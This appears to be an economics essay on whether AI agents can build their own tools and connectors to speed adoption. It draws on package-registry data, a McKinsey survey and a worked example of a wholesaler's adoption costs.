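Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't rewire the factory, an agent may, however, be able to do some of the equivalent work. Stein looked for signs of AI assistance in newly published packages of agent tools, such as a coding agent listed as co-author. The share with such signs in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share made with AI help is probably higher, because not everybody labels it. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build it in-house with coding agents.

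These figures show that tooling is getting easier to make, but not that agents make it unaided, since in most cases a person presumably noticed the need and asked for the tool. The experiments in which agents built their own tools are better evidence on that question, and they succeeded mainly where a program could score the result.

Agents can also adapt to tools that people made for themselves, which would make part of the investment in tools built for agents unnecessary. For example, a browser tool lets an agent use a supplier's ordinary website, so nobody has to write a connector. Stein found that tools of this general kind grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in 16 months. But retailers can prevent this kind of access by blocking automated visitors.

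The strength of this reply depends on what the investment consists of. Suppose adopting the agent takes the wholesaler 12 weeks of programming and 20 weeks of retraining, new procedures and negotiations with the bank. If agents did three quarters of the programming, the total would fall from 32 weeks to 23, or by 28%. Even if the programming took no time, the other 20 weeks would remain. An agent can draft the new procedures, but the clerk still has to learn them and the bank still has to agree. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, 12% of the times Claude chose to stop were to ask for missing credentials or access. Firms that use agents from the start have no old way of working to replace, so they could avoid much of the retraining and may adopt agents fastest.

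The two positions predict different things about the next few models. If agents can make the investment themselves, use should start to rise soon after a release, even in trades for which nobody has built tools. If they can't, use should rise first in firms that have already reorganised, and trades without tools should fall further behind. Lists of published tools will become less useful for checking this, as Stein acknowledges, because a connector an agent writes for one firm may never appear in a public registry. Researchers would need to know what agents build inside firms, which only the firms and their AI providers can now see.
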